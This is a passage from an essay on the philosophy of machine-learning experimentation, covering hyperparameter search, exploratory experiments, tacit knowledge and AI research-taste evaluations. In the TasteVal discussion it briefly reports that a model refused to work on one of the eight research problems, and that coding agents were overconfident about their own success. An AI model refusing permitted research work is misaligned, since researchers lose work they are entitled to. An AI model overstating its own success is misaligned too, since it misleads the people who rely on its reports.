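Even a clear difference between models can have a simple cause, such as a limit on output length. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested a reasoning prompt on spatial questions at several levels of difficulty. At one level, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 32 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. At a harder level, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because their reasoning reached the output limit before they gave an answer in the required format. With a higher limit, the same prompt might have helped them. A report of a prompt's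 effect therefore needs to include the model, the output limit and the required format. This also matters when evaluators use prompts to look for dangerous capabilities, because a prompt that fails on one model or at one setting may work on another.

### Findings that expire

Even a correct finding about a model may stop being useful when the model changes. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), asking for step-by-step reasoning now only marginally helps models trained to reason. Adding worked examples from the dataset, once the stronger version of the technique, makes these models significantly worse. Researchers who still use such examples as a baseline will underrate current models and make their own methods look better than they are, just as an untuned AdamW baseline did for new optimizers.

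Prompts vary in how well they work on newer models. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, found that structured prompts help newer GPT models less than older ones, or even hurt their performance, while Qwen models still benefit substantially. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company's move from Claude 3 Haiku, soon to be retired, to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither people nor an optimizer produced a clearly better one.

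Suppose the messages team finds in March that a certain prompt raises its model's accuracy by 5 points, and checks this properly on fresh messages. In June the company that runs the model updates it, and the gain disappears. The team knew in March that the prompt helped, and this is still true of the March version, but the team no longer uses that version. If the team still believes in July that the prompt helps, that belief is false, so it isn't knowledge, however good the original test was.

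More general findings can remain true after the prompts that revealed them stop helping. "Let's think step by step" has lost most of its effect on the newest models, probably because developers now train models to reason before they answer. Rudyk and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the GPT models. If so, the phrase became redundant because writing out intermediate steps does help with these tasks, and developers trained models to do it.

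*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) finds that a good prompt for GPT-4o need not be good for GPT-5. It recommends that teams record which model each prompt is for and test prompts on the model they will actually use. Laboratories treat thermometer calibrations in a similar way. A technician compares a thermometer with a more accurate one and records, say, that it reads 0.3 degrees too high. This correction applies only to that thermometer and can go out of date, so the certificate names the instrument, the date and the range of temperatures, and the laboratory repeats the comparison at intervals and after any repair. The messages team could keep a set of labelled messages and run both its prompt and a plain one on them after every model update.

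The comparison with calibration has limits. Thermometers usually drift slowly, so a laboratory can estimate how long a calibration will last. A model update can change a prompt's effect suddenly, as if the thermometer had been replaced with another make. A calibration also covers temperatures between the ones tested, because there is good physical reason to expect the error to vary smoothly. There is no such reason to expect a prompt to affect similar questions alike, and the effect of "Please" on one science question did not predict its effect on the next.

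## Experiment without a theory

The messages team can check after every update whether its prompt still helps, even if it never learns why. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science took little interest in work like this. They discussed experiments mostly as tests of theories, in which a theory predicts an outcome and the experimenter checks whether it occurs. The team that tried 100 settings had no theory of which would work best, so it had no prediction to check.

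A search seems to count as an experiment, because the person running it intervenes on the training process, for example by changing the learning rate, and measures what a real program on a real computer then does. Some philosophers might disagree. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) class machine learning as modelling and not as experimentation on material things. But they allow that people can experiment in modelling, since experiments are investigations that involve intervening, and they are writing about scientists who fit models to data about nature.

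Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that experimentation "has a life of its own". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains, scientists may investigate something just because it looks interesting, before any theory of it exists. Hacking also explained how they can trust what they find. People kept believing what they saw through microscopes after Ernst Abbe changed the theory of how microscopes work, because they could inject fluid into a cell and watch it change as expected, and because quite different kinds of microscope showed the same pattern of dots. Searchers can make similar checks by damaging a model on purpose to see whether its score falls, or by repeating a result with independently written code.

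### Ampère's needle

Trial-and-error search most resembles the kind of experiment that the historian of science Friedrich Steinle named exploratory experimentation. In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) says that it typically occurs when researchers have no theory, or even lack the concepts to describe what they see. His main case, outlined in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), is the study of electricity after 1820.

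In July of that year Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a compass needle. Other researchers repeated the experiment easily but struggled even to report it. They were used to forces that attract or repel, but the needle seemed to be neither attracted nor repelled. It turned one way below the wire and the other way above it. The apparatus was only a battery, a wire and a needle, yet describing how they were arranged often took half a page of compass directions, and the description applied only to that arrangement.

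André-Marie Ampère, a mathematics professor in Paris who was new to the subject, began work in September. He tried the needle in different positions. He built a needle that the Earth's magnetism could not turn, and found that it settled at right angles to the wire when placed nearby. He also placed one compass over the wire and another over the battery, which supported the idea that the same thing runs through both. Ampère's *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences, October 2, 1820* calls this electric current, which appears when bodies belong to a conducting circuit, and distinguishes it from electric tension, which appears when non-conducting material keeps two bodies apart. Since a current has a direction, Ampère could replace the half-page descriptions with a rule. If a person lies along the wire, facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head,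 the needle's north pole turns to that person's left.

Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four features in Steinle's account of exploratory experimentation. Experimenters vary conditions systematically. They look for regularities, often of the form "if this, then that". They frequently have to revise their concepts, or invent new ones, to state those regularities. And they often simplify the apparatus until it contains only what the effect requires, as Ampère did when he removed the influence of the Earth.

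Exploration did not settle which concepts were right. Michael Faraday took up the subject in London a year later. He reports in *On some new Electro-Magnetical Motions, and on the Theory of Magnetism* that he had wanted to determine the position of a needle relative to a wire, which led him into a series of experiments. He came to think in terms of lines of force, while Ampère thought of forces acting at a distance between small pieces of current. Physicists agreed on which way the needle turned, but they were still arguing about the two approaches decades later.

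### Forty-eight propellers

Engineers have long worked in a similar way. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, calls the practice parameter variation in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). It means repeatedly measuring a device's performance while systematically changing its features or the conditions it runs in.

One of his cases is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley carried out at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. The theory of the time could not predict propeller performance accurately enough for designers to rely on it. Durand and Lesley began with 48 model propellers, whose designs combined a few values of each of several features, such as blade pitch and width. They ran the models in a wind tunnel and measured each one's thrust and the effort needed to turn it.

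This was effectively a grid search. Durand and Lesley published results for the whole set of propellers, not just the best one, so that a designer could look up a suitable shape for a particular engine and airspeed. The best propeller for one aircraft would have been a poor choice for another.

They did use some theory. To apply results from a small model to a full-sized propeller, they relied on the ratio

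V / (nD),

where V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Two propellers of the same shape should have about the same efficiency when this ratio is the same. The rule follows from general reasoning about physical units and requires no account of how air flows round a blade. Durand and Lesley later compared their models with propellers in flight, because the rule is only approximate.

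### The same runs, reported in two ways

Both cases involved systematic variation, a record that included the poor results, and a search for rules that held across many arrangements. Ampère also revised his concepts. A well-documented search can include all of these. In the search over Adam's epsilon, for example, someone who had never seen the formula could have noticed from the log that Adam behaves more like Heavy Ball as epsilon grows. They might then have stopped treating "adaptive" and "non-adaptive" optimizers as separate kinds.

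When a team reports only the best run from a search, the search has none of these features, even if it consists of the same runs. Suppose the messages team announces only that a learning rate of 0.003 scored 83%. Readers can't tell whether 0.002 scored 82% or 50%, so they can't identify a regularity and have no reason to revise any concept.

Elliott's case shows how much the other results can matter. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass. When they tested nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 billionths of a metre across, they found that a smaller mass could be as toxic as a larger one, or more so, if its total surface area was greater. Surface area may therefore be a better measure of dose for these particles. The researchers could not have discovered this if they had kept only the most toxic sample.

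Scientists also leave exploration out of their publications. Ampère's later descriptions of his work helped hide its exploratory phase from historians, and Steinle reconstructed that phase from papers Ampère wrote during the work. Without those papers, only the published story would remain, much as when nobody keeps the log of a search.

Labeling a result "exploratory" doesn't make up for reporting only the winner. Some writers on scientific method accept selective analysis of data if the researcher labels it exploratory. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research*, object that exploring means mapping unknown ground carefully, and that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment. They want researchers doing exploratory work to report unsurprising and negative results too.

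According to Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, an experiment is exploratory because of its context and aims, and how these shape the way people conduct it. The aims affect which search method to use. Model-guided search tends to find a better setting but gives patchy information about the rest. A grid or random search runs many trials on poor settings, and those trials are useful to someone who wants a general rule. Computing power makes such broad searches practical. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, noticed a similar effect in biology, where instruments that measure many things at once led scientists towards exploratory methods because those methods were efficient.

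### What a winning score tests

Even a good map of the settings doesn't show which conclusions it supports. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The data must fit the claim, and a fit that good must have been unlikely if the claim were false.

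The standard applies to a claim and a procedure together, so the same 83% can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Suppose the team's old system gets 75% of messages right, and the team claims that the winning setting does better. If all 100 settings had a true accuracy of 75%, the chance that any would reach 83% on 1,000 messages would be less than one in a million, so the claim has passed a very severe test even though the team picked the best of 100 results. Now suppose the team claims that the winner's true accuracy is above 80%. If every setting had a true accuracy of exactly 80% and their errors were independent, the best of the 100 would still reach 83% about 60% of the time, so the result hardly tests this claim.

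The search gives even less support to claims about ideas. Suppose all 100 settings included a new kind of layer, and the team concludes that the layer improves neural networks. The best-scoring setting would have included the layer whether or not it helped, so the search could not have produced evidence against the claim. Even if only half the settings had included the layer, a useless layer would still have appeared in the best-scoring setting about half the time.

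A severe test of the idea requires a comparison that could count against it. The team could run equal searches with and without the layer on ten different datasets. If the layer made no difference, the chance of it doing better on all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Ten wins would be strong evidence that the layer helps on datasets like these, as long as the team hadn't chosen the datasets or search ranges to favor it. But the claim about neural networks in general would remain mostly untested.

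### Discovery and justification

A claim that has not passed a severe test can still be worth pursuing. Philosophers traditionally distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting them. On this view, a chemist may get a formula from a dream, as long as the evidence for it comes from somewhere else.

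In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the distinction to explain how scientists can learn from neural networks that nobody understands. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured which inputs mattered most and found three. They used these to form a conjecture, found knots that violated it, refined it, and proved the refined version with a proof that does not depend on the network.

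His other case concerns aftershocks. A network predicted where they would occur much better than the existing theory did, scoring 0.85 to the theory's 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple formula with two fitted parameters predicted aftershocks about as well as the network. Their result undermines any claim that the problem needed a deep network, but, as one would expect from Duede's argument, it doesn't make those physical quantities any less useful.

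Duede writes about the outputs of networks, but the same reasoning applies to searches. A search can produce a candidate setting, and testing it on data that played no part in the search can then justify a claim about its accuracy. For AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres, the justification comes from an exact check.

Search results can count as justification as well as discovery, depending on the claim someone draws from them, and one log usually supports both kinds of claim. Yang and colleagues' 214 random architectures, for example, justified an estimate of the range's average accuracy but could only suggest which architecture was best. Steinle thinks the sharp division between discovery and justification misled philosophers into believing that testing theories was the only role of experiment that mattered for knowledge, and search logs give a practical reason to agree with him.

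### Exploration presented as confirmation

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers present most machine-learning experiments as confirmatory when they are exploratory. Confirmatory research tests an existing hypothesis with a design fixed in advance. In a typical machine-learning paper, researchers introduce a new method that they adjusted while watching the results, then report a comparison in which it performs best.

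The comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because the inventors know their own method best and also choose the datasets, the measure of success and the competing methods. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which such choices could give any method, even a simple baseline, almost any rank. Gundersen (2020) adds in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* that computer scientists often alternate between designing, programming and running an experiment. They can then change the hypothesis to fit the results, and readers see only the final version.

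Adding a significance test doesn't solve the problem, because standard tests assume a random sample from a defined population, and nobody has defined the population of datasets that the usual benchmarks are supposed to come from. Herrmann and colleagues recommend more replications and more neutral comparisons, in which researchers about equally familiar with several existing methods compare them under a plan fixed in advance. They also want journals and conferences to accept exploratory work that aims at insight and doesn't produce a new, higher-scoring method.

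Some researchers reply that open sharing and competition serve machine learning better than formal confirmation. The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) that the field advances quickly because people share data, share code and compete on public tasks with an agreed score. Anyone can rerun a result and try to improve on it within days. Benjamin Recht, who led the ImageNet replication, has also defended this benchmark culture. On this view, the evidence for a method is that other people adopt it and build on it, and a planned confirmatory study would mostly slow them down.

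The record of public benchmarks supports part of this reply. Years of reuse barely changed the ranking of ImageNet models, and Kaggle's public scores predicted its private ones well. Even Herrmann and colleagues say that leaderboards give critics something concrete to argue about. The record on optimizers is much worse. Rerunning the code of a paper with a badly tuned AdamW baseline would have reproduced the inflated speed-up. Wen and colleagues exposed the error by running the kind of comparison that Herrmann and colleagues ask for. Fast benchmarks can replace formal confirmation for claims about how a trained model scores on a task, but they are much less reliable for claims that one method is better than another.

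Fast progress also means many attempts, and a field has to account for their number when it judges results. In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles by plotting graphs and searching for bumps. They usually accepted a bump that was three standard deviations above the background, which has a 0.27% chance of appearing in any one place by luck. After someone pointed out how many graphs they were plotting each year, they raised the requirement to four standard deviations, which lowered that chance to 0.0064%. Over 1,000 places, the expected number of false bumps falls from 2.7 to 0.06. Machine learning has no agreed equivalent, and nobody counts the unpublished attempts behind its new methods.

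### Assumptions built into a search

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that scientists who use machine learning need assumptions to formulate the problem, collect the data, choose a type of model and decide what counts as success. When they ignore these assumptions, they can mistake an arbitrary choice for a discovery. Andrews is arguing against a belief similar to the impression that a search without a theory under test may give, that the data decide everything.

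Searches also depend on people's prior assumptions. People choose the range based on which hyperparameters they think matter and roughly where they expect good values to lie. They choose the score based on which errors they consider important, and the validation set based on what they expect future cases to be like. In the architecture searches, people had already used much of what they knew about good networks to choose the range, but the search method often got the credit.

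The "no free lunch" theorems, due to David Wolpert and others, support Andrews here. They show that no method of learning from data is best for every possible problem. A version for searches, by Wolpert and William Macready, treats every possible way of assigning scores to a finite list of settings as equally likely. The scores seen so far then provide no information about the untried settings, so no rule for choosing the next one can do better on average than picking at random. Model-guided search often beats random search in practice because it assumes that similar settings get similar scores, which is true for most hyperparameters.

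Andrews and Steinle seem to disagree about whether research can proceed without theory because they use the word differently. Andrews counts any background knowledge or concept as theory. Steinle objects to using the word so broadly, because classifying effects as electric or magnetic is a different activity from proposing a hidden cause for them. Termine and colleagues draw on a related distinction between experiments that a theory directs, by predicting what will happen, and experiments that background theory only informs. Most searches are of the second kind. For example, the messages team had no theory that predicted the best learning rate, but it knew enough to rule out values as large as a million.

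The results of a search can reveal some of its mistaken assumptions. For instance, if the best learning rate is the highest one allowed, the range was probably too narrow. But other mistaken assumptions never show up in the scores. If the team's measure of success wrongly treats all errors alike, every candidate is ranked on that basis, and more trials won't reveal the mistake.

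## Practitioners' know-how

Someone has to decide which values a search will try. An engineer may exclude a learning rate of 0.1 because it looks too high for this kind of network, and she may well be right even if she can't give a further reason.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In his best-known example, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), people can recognize a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how, so "we can know more than we can tell". On Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small clues while focusing on something else. Someone hammering a nail uses the feeling of the hammer in their palm but watches the nail, and pianists falter when they start focusing on their fingers.

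A person can also know the rule and lack the skill. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves. By his calculation, the sharpness of each curve, for a given angle of lean, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not help a beginner stay on the bicycle.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

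In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new and powerful gas laser. Published articles described the design, but Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) and later work that no laboratory got the laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had built one. Advice from someone who knew the design but had not built a working laser was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with a successful builder's help.

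Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how the visitors learned where to put the laser's capacitor. It was about the size of a car battery and was joined by a lead to the upper electrode. Because it was heavy, anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, kept the laser from working. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. Visitors could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered. People in the field did not generally explain the difference in terms of inductance until later.

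The success rates alone are weak evidence that personal contact made the difference, because there were few laboratories and those that sought out a builder may have already been more capable or more determined. The capacitor is better evidence, because a visitor would see what a reader of the diagram would miss.

Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over laser builders because they can publish their code, and anyone who runs it also gets the settings that nobody thought worth mentioning. Bad settings spread in the same way. Researchers copied the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe from paper to paper for their AdamW baselines, which made new optimizers seem as much as twice as fast as they were.

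### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge by what prevents people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it. People may be keeping it secret, may not realise that a newcomer lacks it, or may not know themselves that it matters. The position of the capacitor was an example. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work, as in riding a bicycle. A scientist may be able to write out rules for balancing that a machine may be able to follow, but a person can't balance by consulting a formula. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by taking part in its life. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where a rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of one another.

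Much of tuning skill is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Which settings failed, which library default causes trouble and which layers need a smaller learning rate are facts that someone could record, and a complete search log would contain many of them. Tuning involves little bodily skill, but an experienced engineer may see from a training curve that a run is about to fail before she can say which feature she is responding to, somewhat as people recognise a face. This ability comes closest to Collins's somatic kind, and nothing about it suggests that a machine couldn't learn it.

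The collective part consists of the standards engineers need when they have to judge whether a search range is reasonable, whether a baseline is fair and whether an improvement is large enough to matter. When Cooper and colleagues tried to protect researchers from deceptive searches, they had to leave the meaning of "reasonable" to what the field accepts. A reader can see from a log what range a team searched, but needs to know the field to judge whether that range was fair.

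### A guide and a logbook

In 2023 Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* because they could find no comprehensive account of how to get good results from neural networks. They observe that experts get far better results than less skilled people who use apparently similar methods, and that these experts admit some of their practices may not be well justified.

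Much of the playbook turns habits into procedures. It advises engineers to spend most of their trials on understanding the problem and only the last ones on getting the best score. It also tells them to sort the hyperparameters into three groups before each round. If they want to know whether more layers would help, the number of layers is the "scientific" hyperparameter, the one under study. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter, which they must tune separately for each number of layers to make the comparison fair. Others, such as the type of activation function (the simple operation each unit applies to its input), may be "fixed".

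The sorting still takes judgement. Fixing the activation function saves trials, but the conclusion then applies only to that function, unless the engineer has reason to believe that the best activation function doesn't depend on the number of layers. The playbook explains this trade-off, but she has to judge whether the belief is true of her network. It also recommends adopting a change only if the improvement outweighs the added complexity, but gives no formula for weighing the two.

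Meta's logbook for OPT-175B shows engineers making decisions under more pressure. OPT-175B was a language model with 175 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3. Meta trained it on 992 graphics processors in late 2021 and early 2022, and Zhang and colleagues published the engineers' running notes along with the model. Over two months the team restarted training by hand at least 35 times, often because a machine had failed.

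Sometimes the model's error suddenly shot up. The engineers then had to choose which earlier saved copy of the model to restart from and what to change. They usually lowered the learning rate. Early on, they also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, which seemed to steady the training. At one point they replaced AdamW with plain SGD, saw progress stall, and switched back. The model was too large for them to run every option and compare the results.

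The engineers found a rule for choosing where to restart training. The training software multiplied the error by a scaling factor so that small gradients would not be rounded to zero, and it lowered the factor whenever numbers grew too large. The engineers noticed that when training went wrong, this factor collapsed and the signals in the model's last layer surged. They began choosing restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and the signals later settled down.

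Other teams wrote down firmer rules. Google's engineers met about 20 such spikes in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They restarted from a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. They also tested whether bad text in those batches was to blame, but training on the same batches from a different saved copy produced no spike. The playbook likewise gives a procedure for limiting gradients. Engineers record the gradients' usual sizes, set the limit at about the 90th percentile, and lower the learning rate instead if the limit affects more than half of the updates. An inexperienced engineer can follow that procedure, whereas Meta's limit of 0.3 suited one particular run.

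### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent decades documenting its errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and forecasters of distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

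Tuning a small model to lower its loss, the error that training reduces, meets these conditions well. Similar settings usually produce similar losses, and the engineer sees each result within minutes or hours. She may see hundreds in a month. But she gets no feedback on settings she doesn't try. If she believes that high learning rates always fail, she will leave them out of her search and never find out that she is wrong. Results also vary with the random seed, so she may draw lessons from differences due to chance.

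The engineers who trained OPT-175B got feedback quickly but had little chance to run comparisons. After they lowered the learning rate, they could see within hours that training had recovered, but they could not tell whether it would have recovered anyway. An engineer in this position may come to believe firmly in a remedy that was unnecessary. Google's test with the replayed batches was valuable because it could expose this kind of mistake.

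Rare failures in use meet neither condition. Suppose one setting of the message sorter misses an emergency once in 10,000 messages and another misses one twice as often. On 1,000 validation messages, the better setting will show no such failure 90% of the time and the worse one 82%, so the engineer will usually see no difference. She may hear about a missed gas leak months after release, when she has changed the model several times and can't tell which decision caused it. Thousands of searches can make her very good at lowering the loss without teaching her anything about preventing these failures. Kahneman and Klein thought professionals often have reliable intuitions about one part of their job and unreliable ones about another, without noticing where the boundary is.

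### Machines that choose good experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the skill of choosing experiments separately from the skill of programming them. They wrote eight new research problems, including choosing training text, adapting existing language models and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or a language model acts as the researcher, deciding what to try and what to conclude. The same AI coding agent carries out every researcher's experiments and reports the results. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

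For a baseline, they recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the field beforehand, and took the best attempt at each problem. They then compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers on individual problems often differed by factors of ten or more. The average covers seven of the eight problems, because the model refused to work on the other. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's average over up to six runs with the best of two or more human attempts, which favoured the humans in one respect. An attempt by the model cost about $282, against $9,123 for an expert's.

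This is good evidence that a machine can have a skill that experts exercise but can't fully explain. It also suggests that the skill involves more than tuning. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often got one solution working and then only varied its settings, while the stronger runs tended to combine or adapt several published methods. Another model classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found no wholly new component in any of them, or in the human solutions.

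Models can also predict experimental results to some extent, which can spare researchers from running some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeated training gives varying results. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors.

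The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. *rTaste* (2026) notes a related weakness found in studies of coding agents, which were overconfident about their own success. A searcher that doesn't check for luck will sometimes build on a lucky result, even if it otherwise chooses experiments very well.

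The problems in TasteVal also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Jaffe and Sherburn chose them partly because scoring has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes. In four of the problems, they hid the scoring rule and the validation scores from two older Claude models, which then had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, as researchers usually must. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four problems, and no human attempted the harder version.

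### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

A researcher also needs to choose which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%.

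Even the 60% may be largely luck. The standard error of a score on 92 pairs is about 5 points, and Fable 5 was the best of many models. If ten models guessed independently at random, the best would score about 58% on average. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

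The labels are a harder problem, because when the researchers first judged the proposals on their own, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. When Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about, agreement with the researchers in a different pair rose to 68%. Keeping only proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale raised it to 77%, so the human figure describes the clearest cases, after discussion.

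Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the model in *TASTE* had a fair chance to think. One reader estimated that the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. Others asked whether models would improve if they too could debate one another.

The main limitation, which more time would not fix, is that nobody carried out the proposals. TASTE measures whether a model shares the experts' preferences, and a model that disagreed with them might have been right. The experts have had little chance to learn how good their judgement is, because a research direction can take years to prove its worth and people rarely find out what a rejected one would have produced. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, the experts' agreement after discussion is weak evidence that they were correct.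 The low scores on TASTE do show that nobody can yet infer from a model's success at TasteVal, which measures whether its experiments succeed, that it will choose safety research as experts would.

### Does the skill belong to a community?

Collins and Thorne would have expected models to struggle with this kind of judgement. They argue that scientists learn what to take seriously mostly by talking to other experts in small groups, and that language models, which learn from text, have no access to those conversations. Their main example is a paper that Collins sent to several gravitational-wave physicists. It looked professional and its equations were mostly explained, but the physicists decided not to pursue it, using criteria that were almost all unwritten. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the style of a familiar kind of attack on relativity.

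In TASTE, discussion brought the researchers' judgements closer together, which fits this account. This is not strong support, because correcting a misread proposal would have the same effect without any knowledge held by a community.

Collins and Thorne also claim more broadly that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people have written down more of the answers. This is hard to reconcile with TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems themselves and kept them private, so a model could not have learned the solutions from text. It could learn from text about the methods it combined, but it had to run its own experiments to determine which combinations worked. The claim also conflicts with a case that Chuma and colleagues discuss, in which the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Mathematicians learned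 of the counterexample in July 2026, and nobody had written it down before it was found with Fable's help.

Collins and Thorne do allow for machines in one kind of science, which they call hypernormal, where experts agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving a long series of set puzzles. They see no reason why a machine that can master a game with fixed rules shouldn't contribute to such work. Tuning for a fixed score and the problems in TasteVal are close to this description, but deciding which score to use, or whether the problem deserves the effort, is not.

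A machine that has the skill may be no better than a person at putting it into words. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued against Polanyi in 1976 that solving a problem requires no tacit knowledge, only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a solution, both of which a search has. But Chuma and colleagues point out that the strongest systems, from AlphaGo to those that now prove theorems, also need a way of judging which candidates are worth trying, and that this judgement is stored in learned parameters that nobody can translate into rules. They conclude that an exact test moves the tacit part of the work elsewhere but does not remove it.

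A team that hands its tuning to an agent receives a well-tuned model and perhaps a complete log, but its engineers no longer get the practice through which people acquire the skill. Chuma and colleagues cite a study of software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, in which those who used an AI assistant understood the library less well afterward than those who didn't. If tuning works the same way, the engineers may become less able to notice when the agent has mistaken a lucky seed for an improvement.

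## Knowing that it works and knowing why: the alchemy debate

Critics of AI have long compared the field to alchemy, though they have meant different things by it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the comparison in 1965 in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. He was writing about programs that followed explicit rules for handling symbols, and about predictions that such programs would soon match human intelligence. He thought researchers had mistaken early successes on easy problems for progress towards a goal their methods would never reach, much as alchemists had when they tried to make gold.

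The critics who revived the comparison in 2017 agreed that the methods worked. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper that had proved its worth. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since used the word in an argument about AI safety.)

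### The speech

Rahimi granted that alchemy had worked too. It contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, although alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. His argument about machine learning has four premises:

1. The methods of deep learning work.
2. The people who use them mostly can't explain why.
3. Methods that nobody can explain fail in ways that nobody can predict.
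4. Systems that affect health care and public debate should rest on verifiable knowledge.

He concluded that the field should put more effort into explaining its methods.

One of his examples was a two-layer network that only multiplied its input by one matrix and then by another. Its task was to imitate a third matrix. Gradient descent, the basic method behind SGD and Adam, made quick progress and then slowed almost to a halt before reaching the answer, even though the gradient had not vanished.

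The third matrix was badly conditioned, meaning that it stretched some inputs far more than others. A simpler problem shows why that causes trouble. Suppose the error forms a bowl whose curvature in some direction is λ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom, along that direction, by

1 − ηλ.

If λ is more than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. If the steepest direction curves 100,000 times as much as the flattest, a safe step shortens the distance along the flattest direction by at most 0.002%, and halving it takes about 35,000 steps.

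The matrix in the speech had a condition number (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest) of 10²⁰, which a colleague thought suspiciously high. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht reported similar behaviour at 10⁵. The example shows that people can rely on gradient descent daily without knowing a simple case in which it fails. The failure can still be explained, since optimization textbooks cover bad conditioning.

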